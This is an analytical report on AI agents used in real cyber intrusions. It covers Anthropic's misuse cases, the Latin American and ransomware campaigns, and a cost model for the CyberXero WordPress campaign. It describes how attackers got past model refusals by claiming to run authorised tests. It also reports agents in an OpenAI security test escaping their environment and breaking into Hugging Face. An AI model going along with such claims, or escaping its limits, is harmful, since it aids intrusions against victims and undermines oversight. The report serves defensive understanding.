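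Even when Anthropic has the conversations, it may not recognise the harm. In one case in the report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps while advertising the service as fully human. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. A request to test a login page is similar, because the text alone doesn't show whether the user owns the page.

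Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their conversations. This protects their secrets but leaves investigators with few records to examine. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This monitoring could catch an attack in progress, but reconstructing a campaign months later, as SOCRadar did from CyberXero's files, would still be much harder.

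The provider may also be wrong about who is using an account. Programs connect to Claude with an API key, a kind of long password linked to the account that is billed. Someone who steals a key can sell it or run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner. According to Anthropic, one political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Another group, of extortionists, used a single victim's key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain in that time. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers' systems, not its own.

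Resellers make identification even harder. One account in the report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Banning such an account cuts off everyone using it, but the provider may never learn who they were. Anthropic also found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

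How CyberXero got access to Claude Code is unknown. If the operator was in Russia, which is not certain, they would have needed a false location or somebody else's account, because Anthropic doesn't offer its service there.

### GTG-20006 and the criminal cases

The September report is the best public evidence of what Anthropic's records can show. Its main espionage case is GTG-20006, Anthropic's name for a group linked to Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance, so it isn't a count of victims.

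The group's confirmed thefts included the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They also included more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. To reach travellers connected with Ukraine, the group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels.

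Anthropic found that the group used AI at every stage. Agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Humans were still in charge, and Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy because a person chose each target, although some scheduled jobs ran without anyone involved.

The report's other hacking cases range from organised extortion to a political campaign by one person.

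| Group | Who was behind it | Results that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Stole data on about 200 customers of one software company and more than a terabyte from a technology provider |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal operation | Took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought $1.5–2.5 million; attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
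| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political hacker | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets linked to European politics |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | Targeted about 50 organisations; took student data and citizens' records |

The GTG-50014 affiliates are probably the best guide to what CyberXero might have done with its agents, since both broke into systems for money. After breaching the software company, the affiliates copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. Based on its records of the conversations, Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work. Nobody has published an equivalent finding about the Kharkiv records.

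The hacker GTG-50029 used methods closer to CyberXero's. GTG-50029 used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and the attack worked on at least four websites. Developing such an attack is harder than anything Claude Code is known to have done for CyberXero. GTG-50029's 14 successes out of 42 aren't evidence of a typical result, because Anthropic chose the case for being notable.

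Anthropic reports that the group GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and that all of them failed.

### How Anthropic found them and what it did

Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed any of these hacking groups. But it says it began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project. SOCRadar's findings could likewise have prompted an investigation of CyberXero.

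Detection methods should stay private because attackers would adapt to them, but readers can't judge how much harm Anthropic prevented without knowing when it noticed each group. The company says it disrupted every operation, although the attackers in several of them had already stolen a great deal. GTG-20006 alone had hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

Anthropic banned accounts linked to the ShinyHunters affiliates and contacted the affiliates' victims. It also banned the Chinese-speaking group's accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. Anthropic says that in each case it also used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and other companies.

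*Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) states that security experts largely welcomed Anthropic's report, which analyses several campaigns in more depth than similar reports from OpenAI. Martin also points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures for misuse. The published cases could be most of the serious ones or a tiny fraction of them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the cases look, because it sells the product the attackers used and wants customers to trust its safeguards. Outsiders can check some of the technical details it published, but not its account of the conversations.

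Anthropic's earlier reports show how quickly agents went from a novelty to a standard tool in such cases. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who used Claude Code to scan thousands of systems that staff use to log in remotely. That November, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 targets and got into a handful.

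### The safeguards in autumn 2026

Anthropic had several safeguards in place when SOCRadar published its findings. The model itself refuses some requests, including some of CyberXero's. Separate automatic filters, called classifiers, examine the traffic and block certain kinds of content. The filters against hacking are stricter on the most capable models, Fable and Mythos, than on the others.

The filters may explain why Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, but Fable was available for only part of the period the September report covers, and attackers may have preferred cheaper models. Better evidence that the filters worked comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that tried to copy the hacking abilities of American models into its own. It gave up on Fable because the safeguards got in the way. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, and to another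 American company's best model, because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. An attacker could also switch from Fable to a less protected Claude model.

Bans have a similar weakness. In another copying campaign, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Few criminals could afford to run so many accounts, but they can buy access from a reseller that does. Anthropic therefore tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them all at once. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

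Anthropic also tries to cut off the supply of stolen accounts. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reported in August that the company had started locking accounts after malware stole their owners' login sessions. Locking an account protects its owner and makes the stolen session useless to whoever bought it.

Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program for legitimate security work. *ArmourCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes it as meant for organisations whose defensive analysis could otherwise look like an attack. Anthropic reviews the applications itself and still blocks prohibited uses for everyone it accepts. In October it expanded the programme to three levels of access, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026).

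The expansion followed results from Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find flaws in software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws. The figure shows how much these models can help defenders when the safeguards are relaxed, but not how many of the flaws were serious or have been repaired.

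### Do safeguards hinder defenders?

Cisco Talos objected in August 2026 that filters meant to stop attackers also affect defenders, who need to do many of the same things, such as scanning systems, studying malicious programs and testing whether a flaw lets someone in. Criminals can ignore the rules and look for another tool, while a security team at a bank may have to stop or wait for permission.

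Anthropic's answer is to check who the user is. CyberXero told the model that its work was an authorised test, which is also what an honest tester would say. No filter can reliably tell the two apart by their words, but a review of the applicant's organisation often can. Anthropic makes this argument about biology, where it found that filters can't identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both good and bad uses.

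This is a good answer for established security companies but a weaker one for everyone else. The owners of small WordPress sites most needed help against CyberXero, but few of them have a security team that could apply. Independent researchers who look for flaws in WordPress add-ons might also struggle to prove they belong in the programme. The size of this problem is hard to judge without figures for the legitimate requests that Claude blocks or the applications that Anthropic rejects.

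Verification also has risks. One attacker in the September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted, so a record of legitimate security work doesn't guarantee that someone is honest. Anthropic adds that some groups try to reach restricted models through the outside organisations that have access to them, so each newly approved organisation is a new target.

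### Can attackers simply switch tools?

If attackers can switch to another model, strict safeguards at one company mostly move crime elsewhere. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without a provider who can watch the conversations or ban them. In November 2026, Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies training data, published a comparison using 1,849 misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model broke the test's rules on 44% of them, while every closed frontier model, meaning a top model that only its maker can run or license, did so on less than 16%.

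Attack software is also hard to withdraw. ARTEX, an attack framework, was once available on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the ARTEX control panels found exposed on the internet appeared after its removal, since people who already had copies could keep using them and pass them on. The removal didn't stop the spread, but it may have slowed it, since nobody knows how many panels there would have been otherwise.

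But switching models has drawbacks for attackers. Even the open-weight model in Scale AI's test stayed within the rules on 56% of the prompts, and running a large model privately takes expensive hardware. Attackers also seem to value access to the best closed models. They steal keys to Claude and pay resellers for it, and GTG-50020 tried to reach an unreleased version. Stolen keys also provide free computing and a false identity, which explains some of the demand for them but not the attempts to reach an unreleased model.

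Scale AI's percentages measure how often a model's answers broke the rules, not whether those answers would help someone break into a website, so they can't be used to work out how much switching models would have hindered CyberXero. An attacker can also retry a refused request, so a model that breaks the rules on 15% of prompts may still be useful to a patient attacker. The WordPress campaign used known flaws and existing tools, so a weaker model might have been good enough.

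Switching would also have made the operation harder to investigate. An attacker who runs a model on their own machine leaves no conversations or payment records with a provider. Unless they expose their working directory, investigators have to look for traces on the victims' servers.

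## Other intrusions in which investigators found AI agents

Security researchers have also reconstructed AI-assisted intrusions from outside, using servers that attackers left exposed, scripts they left behind and machines they broke into. Six cases published in 2026 are similar enough to CyberXero's campaign to compare with it. They include thefts from governments, banks and an internet provider, and two ransomware operations.

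### Government and bank data in Latin America

Trend Micro gives the most detailed lists of what an agent did. It describes two campaigns in Latin America, which it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 and SHADOW-AETHER-064. The intruder behind SHADOW-AETHER-040 misconfigured the server that controlled the attacks, which exposed the intruder's conversations with a command-line agent running on Claude. According to those conversations, the Spanish-speaking intruder got into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026.

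The intruder found weak servers with ordinary scanning software and planted web shells on them. The agent then used the web shells to explore the internal network, read configuration files and logs, collect passwords and try them on other machines, and search databases and copy them out. It also wrote scripts to exploit flaws that a scanner had found. So the agent helped somewhat with entry, but most of the tasks Trend Micro lists came after the intruder had a foothold.

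The intruder had the agent keep notes in a separate folder for each victim. A model doesn't remember earlier sessions, but the agent could resume an unfinished job days later by rereading these notes.

Trend Micro describes the agent as a supervised assistant. The intruder interrupted and corrected it when it went in an unwanted direction. The agent often refused requests that named a government target, and the intruder needed several attempts to get past the refusals by claiming the work was an authorised test.

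Gambit Security, another security company, very probably describes the same intruder. By its count, the attacks reached ten government bodies and one financial institution within a month, exposed about 195 million identities and took roughly 150 gigabytes of data. The intruder sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code and passed information to an OpenAI model for analysis. Trend Micro counted six government bodies, but over a shorter period, so the two counts are compatible. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million identities must include duplicates, people who have died or people living elsewhere.

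The second campaign targeted financial organisations in Brazil from April 2026. Trend Micro had no conversations to read, but it inferred that an agent was involved because scripts contained the agent's reasoning about what to do next. It couldn't identify the model. The agent's tasks were much the same as in Mexico, from exploring networks to copying data, but much less is known about the human.

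Trend Micro considers the two groups separate, mainly because the second group's files are in Portuguese, and sees their similar methods as a sign that such attacks are spreading. The similarity could also come from the agents, since models trained on the same public material may well suggest the same popular tools to different users.

Some of the attacks failed. Where a victim had configured its network well, the agent found no way to move from the first machine to the others.

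### Two ransomware operations

Two companies investigated Aurora, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, and describe its use of AI differently. CloudSEK (2026) found an Aurora operator's home directory open on the internet, with a record of activity from April to July. The operator had attacked more than 20 organisations in nine countries and gained substantial access at 17. Most of the work was conventional, as the operator ran the same sequence of standard tools on every network and mostly used attack code that other people had published. In the final weeks of the record, the operator used Cursor, a coding agent from SpaceX, to draft attack plans in Russian.

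Gambit had six weeks of Cursor's session logs, which show that the agent helped carry out the intrusions as well as plan them. The logs begin on 8 April and cover ten organisations, according to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the operators brought in the agent only after they had login details or another route into the network. The agent then scanned internal systems, checked what each account could do, set up remote connections and attempted attacks.

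The Cursor agent used by the Russian-speaking hackers wasn't especially reliable. Many commands failed at first, and some worked only after the hackers refined their instructions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* adds that the agent didn't always achieve its stated objectives. Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies* reports that Reuters counted at least seven companies the group had breached but couldn't establish how much the agent had helped.

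In these sessions, Cursor used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was far from the company's most capable model by then. Counting only attacks that involved Claude Code would therefore miss some that involved Claude through other tools.

UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory Aurora Ransomware and AI Assisted Exploitation* describes Gambit's ten targets as additional to CloudSEK's, but without a list of names nobody can rule out an overlap, so adding the two totals could count some victims twice.

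In October, SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) reported on affiliates of two other gangs. An affiliate breaks into organisations and uses a gang's encryption program in return for a share of the ransom. These affiliates had built an attack framework called Phantom, which they ran through OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They connected it to commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. One exposed directory held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions.

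The Hacker News reports that a person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step the agent carried out. SOCRadar's estimate of 62 organisations is for targets, not successful break-ins.

When a model refused, the operator reworded the request as an authorised test instead of switching models. OpenRouter offers so many models that switching would have been easy, so rewording must have worked often enough to be more convenient. This weakens the argument that strict safeguards push criminals to another provider, at least while rewording a request gets past the safeguards this easily.

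SOCRadar attributes much of the affiliates' reach to reused passwords. In one case, a single password opened the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security software. Both an agent and a simple script can try a stolen password on every system very quickly. The attackers' own logs show mixed results against corporate security products. The attackers had also developed an attack on the WordPress flaws from CyberXero's campaign, but SOCRadar doesn't list it among the attacks they used. Ahmed reports that the servers also held 46 builds of encryption software, so these intruders were preparing to extort victims themselves, whereas CyberXero sold access.

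### Attacks timed in minutes and hours

Google's threat intelligence team described a faster attack in September. A financially motivated group used a framework of several AI agents to steal thousands of credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, who expects criminals to favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

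The thousands of credentials may have come from far fewer victims, since one company's server can hold dozens of keys. The six hours cover the attack but not the work of building the framework, which could have taken weeks. The agents were "autonomous" in the sense that they ran with little supervision, but someone still had to decide what they should steal and find a way to profit from it.

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes an attack on an unnamed internet provider. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruder was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. Within 13 minutes, there were web shells on three more servers.

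The evidence of AI use is that the provider's compromised servers were contacting an internet address that hosted the control panel of CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for authorised penetration testing. Microsoft says that this links the attack to a copy of the platform the attacker controlled, but that it doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work.

The intruder's response to failure is the best hint that an agent was involved. After a failed login, the intruder tried different accounts and settings. When the servers couldn't connect directly to an outside machine, the intruder built a relay inside the network within minutes, while other tasks continued. A fixed script would probably have stopped at these obstacles, but a skilled human team with good tools might not have, so the behaviour makes an agent likely but doesn't prove it.

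The timing is also less precise than it looks, because it starts from the first command that Microsoft recovered, and the intruder may have studied the provider for days before that. CyberXero's software planted 32 web shells in 61 seconds, compared with this intruder's three in 13 minutes, but it had an easier task. CyberXero already controlled the admin panels of the sites, while the intruder at the internet provider first had to find a way from one server to the next.

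ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw similar habits in seven other intrusions. The victims included a government organisation, a national rail operator and a retailer. Microsoft doesn't attribute the seven to one operator or confirm that CyberStrikeAI was involved, so they are possible further cases rather than part of the same campaign.

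### The cases side by side

| Case | Evidence | AI tool | Stages the AI handled | What the human did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberXero | Attacker's open directory | Claude Code and PentAGI | Scanning, exploit chaining, reconnaissance, some work after entry | Chose and pursued the Ukrainian targets | 429 admin panels; over 628,000 records, mostly from the manual campaign |
| SHADOW-AETHER-040 | Conversations on the attacker's exposed server | Claude, through a command-line agent | Writing attack scripts, exploring networks, trying passwords, copying data | Corrected the agent and got past its refusals | Six Mexican government bodies in nine days |
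| SHADOW-AETHER-064 | Attack scripts and programs | Not identified | Scanning, exploring networks, collecting passwords, copying data | Mostly unknown | Data from Brazilian financial organisations |
| Aurora | Open directory; Cursor session logs | Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Gambit's logs | Planning, internal scanning, attack attempts | Supplied the way in and refined failed instructions | Access at 17 organisations in CloudSEK's files; agent used on ten in Gambit's |
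| September credential thefts | Google's investigation | A framework of several agents | Stealing credentials | Unclear | Thousands of credentials in under six hours |
| October ransomware affiliates | Seven exposed servers | OpenCode with commercial models | Carrying out the steps of the intrusion | Wrote a prompt for each victim and approved each step | Estimated 62 targets |
| Internet provider | Victim's servers and the attacker's control panel | CyberStrikeAI | Not established | Not established | Subscriber records; web shells on three servers |

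Some of these results count targets, some count organisations and some count stolen credentials, so ranking the attackers by these numbers would be meaningless. A target may not have been broken into, an organisation may have lost one password or everything it had, and a single theft can yield thousands of credentials.

### What attackers delegate

Attackers most often give agents the work that follows the break-in. In the Latin American campaigns and in Gambit's Aurora logs, agents mapped the internal network, looked for passwords and worked out what each account could reach. This work suits a language model because it involves reading a lot of text, such as settings and error messages, and the agent finds out within seconds whether a command worked. A wrong guess usually doesn't set the attacker back much, unless it sets off an alarm.

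Agents also write the small scripts that an intrusion needs. Trend Micro points out that these scripts differ each time, so security products that recognise known hacking tools are less likely to catch them. Avoiding detection could matter as much to an attacker as saving time.

Intruders used AI less consistently to gain entry. Aurora's operators already had login details or a route in. The intruder in Mexico relied on ordinary scanners and web shells, with some help from the agent. CyberXero stands out because its agents' listed tasks include scanning and exploit chaining, which come before or during entry. This may reflect its business model, since an access broker profits from getting into many systems and can leave the slow work inside each network to the buyer.

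Attackers now use agents to copy data as well. Trend Micro lists copying among the agent's tasks in both campaigns it describes. It is therefore quite plausible that an agent copied the Kharkiv records, although what other attackers did isn't evidence of what CyberXero did.

People mostly chose the targets themselves. The October affiliates wrote a separate prompt for each victim. The Aurora operator in CloudSEK's files always avoided Russia and other former Soviet countries, which looks like a rule that a person set. A human also chose each target in Anthropic's GTG-20006 case. Attackers choose victims based on what they can sell, whom they can extort and which police force they fear, and a mistake can have serious consequences.

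People also had to get the agents past refusals. The intruder in Mexico, Aurora's operators, the October affiliates and CyberXero all claimed to be doing authorised tests. Making this claim takes persistence but no technical skill.

Close supervision, as in the October case, doesn't prove that the agent needed it. A criminal may check every command because the agent makes mistakes, or because one careless command could alert the victim and ruin weeks of work.

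### Why these cases came to light

In four of the seven cases, including CyberXero's, the main evidence comes from servers that the attackers left open. A similar mistake helped in the case of the internet provider, where Microsoft investigated the victim's machines and could connect them to CyberStrikeAI because the attacker's control panel was visible at a public address.

Careless criminals are therefore probably overrepresented in the published cases. If they also tend to be less skilled, these cases may understate what an agent can do for an expert. But using agents could also cause carelessness, since somebody who lets an AI system set up a server may not notice that it is open to the internet. The published cases can't show which effect is stronger.

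The method also makes it easier to show that an attacker used AI than that an attacker did not. An agent's session logs are easy to follow, while an attacker who types commands by hand leaves at most a list of them. Researchers who find both kinds of record will find the agent's much easier to write about.

Security companies then choose what to publish. An exposed server with no sign of AI is a less interesting story in 2026, so they may never report many such finds. Gambit described the Mexican breach in an announcement that it had raised $61 million, where a dramatic case helped to show investors and customers why its work mattered. This incentive doesn't make Gambit's figures wrong, but because companies publish selectively, we can't use the number of published AI cases to work out what share of all intrusions involved an agent.

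Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) notes that its examples don't cover every technique or every attacker who uses AI. According to TechBriefly's *AI lowering barriers for large scale cyberattacks Microsoft says* (2026), in March Microsoft had seen only early experiments with agents and no use at scale. By December it had described an intrusion tied to an agent platform and seven more that looked similar. Agent use has very probably grown, but researchers have also learned what to look for, so the published cases can't show by how much.

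The table also leaves out attackers whom safeguards stopped, because a criminal who gave up after repeated refusals left no intrusion to investigate. Every case in it involves someone who got useful work out of a model, so the cases show that claiming to be a tester can work but not how often it fails.

Anthropic's own records don't cover attackers who use other models. Google suspects that one China-linked group ran an open-weight model on cloud servers it had broken into, where no AI provider could monitor its use. Outside investigators could still find such a group through its victims.

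How the cases were selected matters much less for showing what is possible. One well-documented case is enough to show that a criminal can get an agent to search a government database and copy it, though showing that criminals usually do this would require a representative sample.

### What comparison can show about cost

The cases give a rough idea of how much attention an attacker still has to give an agent. In Gambit's account of the Mexican case, the attacker used more than 1,000 prompts for 11 organisations, an average of at least 90 each. The October affiliates' 8,257 messages for 62 targets average about 133 each. The two averages aren't comparable, because the second probably includes the agent's replies and one directory may not hold all the sessions. Still, both intruders gave their agents repeated instructions.

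They don't show how long the work took. A prompt can take five seconds or an hour of thought, and nobody has published how many hours these attackers worked or a full account of what they paid for AI, servers and stolen passwords. It is also hard to estimate how much time and money went into failed attacks. If an agent breaks into three companies after its operator has spent weeks on 30 others, those weeks are part of the effort behind the three successes.

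Comparing these cases can't show how much the AI affected how far each attacker got, because the cases differ in too many other ways. The September group wanted credentials, while Aurora wanted ransoms. The attackers also used different models against different defences, and they probably differed in skill.

TechBriefly describes a case in which a Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills used AI services to breach more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks, about 17 a day. Amazon believes an attack on this scale would previously have required a larger and more capable team. This informed opinion may well be right, but Amazon had no hacker of the same ability working without AI for comparison.

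Comparing one attacker's work before and after they adopted an agent would remove some of these differences. CloudSEK's Aurora files may allow this, because they show the operator using conventional tools for months and Cursor only near the end. Somebody with the full record could count the organisations breached per week in each period. Those counts could still mislead, because the operator gained experience over the same months and may have saved the hardest networks for the agent. Gambit's logs also show Cursor in use from 8 April. If those logs belong to the same operator, the operator was already using AI in the earlier period.

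## Whether coding agents make intrusion cheaper

For a criminal, the cost of an intrusion has four parts:

- Labour: the hours spent choosing targets, building tools, attacking and finding buyers.
- Skill: whatever the criminal already has to know, or has to pay somebody else to know.
- Tool fees: servers, software, stolen passwords and the use of AI models.
- Risk of capture: the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss that would follow, such as prison or seized money.

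A coding agent may save an intruder weeks of labour, but it may also add model fees and leave a record of the crime on an AI company's servers.

Someone who can't write attack tools, and can't find a trustworthy partner who can, stays out of intrusion altogether. If coding agents remove that barrier, the number of attackers can grow even though an experienced criminal saves very little.

The cost also depends on how many sites the criminal attacks. Some of it comes only once, such as writing the attack software and renting servers. Call this fixed cost F. The rest comes again with each target, such as the computing time for a scan or a person's time reading the results. Call the cost per target v. If the criminal attacks n targets and gets into s of them, each successful entry costs

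(F + nv) / s

This equals F/s + v × (n/s), where n/s is the number of targets the attacker tries for each success. In CyberXero's one published run, n was 4,708 and s was 429, so the operator tried about eleven sites for each admin panel. An extra dollar per target would have added about eleven dollars to the cost of a panel.

The cost per target also determines who is worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, argues that automation and lower marginal costs have historically caused the most disruptive changes in attackers' behaviour. When marginal cost (v in the formula) falls close to zero, even a village bakery's website becomes a worthwhile target.

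### A worked example with invented prices

Nobody outside the operation knows F or v for CyberXero, so the costs in this example are invented. If the operator spent $5,000 building the campaign (F) and $0.50 on each target (v), the targets would have added $2,354, for a total of $7,354. That is about $17 for each of the 429 panels. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per success |
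|---|---|
| F = $5,000, v = $0.50 | $17 |
| An agent halves the fixed cost to $2,500 | $11 |
| An agent halves the cost per target to $0.25 | $14 |
| A model examines every site, at $5 each | $67 |
| The operator repeats the run ten times with the same success rate | $7 |
| Only 32 of the 429 panels turn out to be worth selling | $230 |

At these prices, the fixed cost makes up about two thirds of the total, so help with building the software saves more than help with each site. Having a model examine every site, instead of scanning with a script, would nearly quadruple the cost of a panel. Repeating the run spreads the fixed cost over more panels, so the agent's help in building the software saves less per panel.

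The last row makes the biggest difference, and it is unrelated to AI. A broker earns money only from access that somebody buys. If most of the 429 panels belonged to abandoned blogs, the operation cost far more per sellable panel than its success rate suggests.

The missing values include the hours the operator worked, the bill for AI models, the rent for eight machines, and whether the operator paid for Cobalt Strike or used a pirated copy. The risk of capture is even harder to estimate, though leaving the working directory open must have raised it.

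In the Ukrainian campaign, by contrast, a person studied each organisation, so most of the cost was probably v. If each organisation took $1,000 of work, there was no fixed cost, and the four thefts and seven unconfirmed attempts were the only attempts, each theft would have cost $2,750. An agent that halved the time spent on reconnaissance and entry would save half of that. The same agent could therefore help with the software in one campaign and with the research in the other.

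### Mass attacks without coding agents

The saving from an agent is the difference between what the attacker spent and what the same attacker would have spent without it. Nobody can observe the second amount directly, so the nearest substitute is what similar operations spent without an agent.

Criminals attacked WordPress sites in bulk long before CyberXero. Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) has a chapter on attacks in 2024, the year before Anthropic first released Claude Code. The chapter includes the malicious requests that Wordfence blocked or logged.

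WP-SHELLSTORM, the China-linked group that SOCRadar exposed in July 2026, is a closer comparison because it also sold access and left its files open. SOCRadar counted more than 1.4 million target domains, over 5,700 active web shells and attack tools for 27 known flaws, one of which dates from 2020. By these measures, the operation was far larger than CyberXero's published run, and SOCRadar doesn't mention AI in its account.

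The group's success rates varied enormously from flaw to flaw:

- A flaw in a caching add-on worked on about 17,000 of 45,000 targets, or 38%.
- A flaw in another WordPress add-on worked on 3,378 of 46,600, or 7%.
- A flaw in an add-on for Joomla, a competitor of WordPress, worked on 77 of 560,000, or about one in 7,300.

CyberXero's 9% is well within this range. The same attackers with the same servers could succeed often or rarely depending on how many site owners had installed a fix, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the attacker had an agent.

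Speed is equally weak evidence, because ordinary automation can work as fast as WP-SHELLSTORM did. WP-SHELLSTORM had 24 machines download the same file within one second. It had already spent two days in early May copying 613 configuration files from 11 systems belonging to nine organisations. Some of those files held passwords and keys to cloud services.

The comparison is limited, however, because the group's members could have consulted a chatbot on another machine, which might not appear in the command history and scripts that SOCRadar read. The case shows that an access broker can reach this scale without a visible set of agents, but it doesn't show that the group used no AI.

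wp2shell, the chain of WordPress flaws on CyberXero's list, raises the same difficulty. According to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), an article from a security centre at the University of Texas, attackers were using the flaws about 90 minutes after WordPress published its fix on 17 July. The security company Patchstack, which watched it happen, said this was "not surprising anymore". It described a routine in which one person reads the fix, another builds a scanner and the scanner then tests everything.

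Public attack code for the full chain was circulating by 20 July, according to SOCRadar's *WordPress wp2shell Vulnerability (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026). On 21 July, the US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The company watchTowr found more than 100 unauthorised administrator accounts on its decoy sites. CyberXero was therefore one of many attackers to use wp2shell, and probably not one of the first.

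Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, said attack code now appears within hours of a fix, when it used to take more than a day. AI may be part of the reason, because attackers can use a model to work out what a fix repairs. But the sources don't identify who attacked in those first 90 minutes or what tools they used. By mid-2026 almost any criminal could use a model, so it is impossible to be certain that any recent group of attackers worked without one.

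### What an agent adds to public attack code

Claude Code's most likely contribution to the WordPress attacks was adapting public code, which is ordinary programming. This help might save a skilled programmer a few days, and it might save someone who can't program the cost of hiring a programmer. Both savings lower F in the formula.

Saving time can also raise s, because fewer sites stay exposed as a fix spreads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator with an agent starts early enough to get into 9.1% of the targets, while the same operator without one starts later and gets into 5%. At the prices in the worked example, both runs cost the same in total, but each panel costs $17 in the early run and $31 in the late one.

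An agent can also read an error and try something else, whereas a script makes the same attempt on every site. *The Illusion of a Lock*, a guest article on the blog of the website security company Sucuri, gives an extreme example from 2026. Agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large public host of AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Most of them failed, but an agent could move on to another approach or build on what a different agent had found. A human team could not sustain that many failures.

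This persistence is less useful for finding undiscovered flaws, as the author's own experiment shows. In a closed laboratory, he used Claude Opus 4.8 to search dozens of small WordPress add-ons. The model read tens of thousands of lines of code and picked out the parts that deserved attention. However, it also described a permission check that didn't exist, and it rated one flaw as very likely exploitable, but the attack failed in testing. He had to reproduce every suspected flaw himself before he could count it.

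A coding agent's confident errors matter less in a mass attack. If the agent wrongly identifies a site as vulnerable, the attack fails and the software moves on to the next address. In a campaign against hand-picked targets, a false lead can waste a day or alert the victim. Confident errors therefore reduce the savings from using an agent more in an operation like CyberXero's Ukrainian campaign than in the WordPress one.

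### Does the open directory show that the attacker was a beginner?

An attacker who leaves stolen data on an open server may still be skilled, so the mistake doesn't show that AI made the rest of the operation possible. WP-SHELLSTORM made the same mistake, although SOCRadar judged that group professional, with medium-to-high technical ability, and its main web shell had four layers of disguise. After apparently noticing the exposure, the group deleted entries from the server's log, but SOCRadar had already seen the files. In eSecurityPlanet's *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed*, Jacob Krell of the security company SuzuLabs calls the operation "industrialized cybercrime made visible" by that one open directory.

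The inference is weaker still because every attacker researchers find this way has made the mistake, whether beginner or expert. The mistake would be useful evidence if beginners with agents made it much more often than skilled attackers do, but nobody has published a comparison.

The tokens CyberXero left in plain text are also weak evidence of how skilled the attacker was. Programmers leave keys in scripts because it is convenient, and criminals who expect nobody else to read the files have even less reason to hide them. Leaving the tokens exposed was careless, but protecting one's own files is a different skill from breaking into other people's systems.

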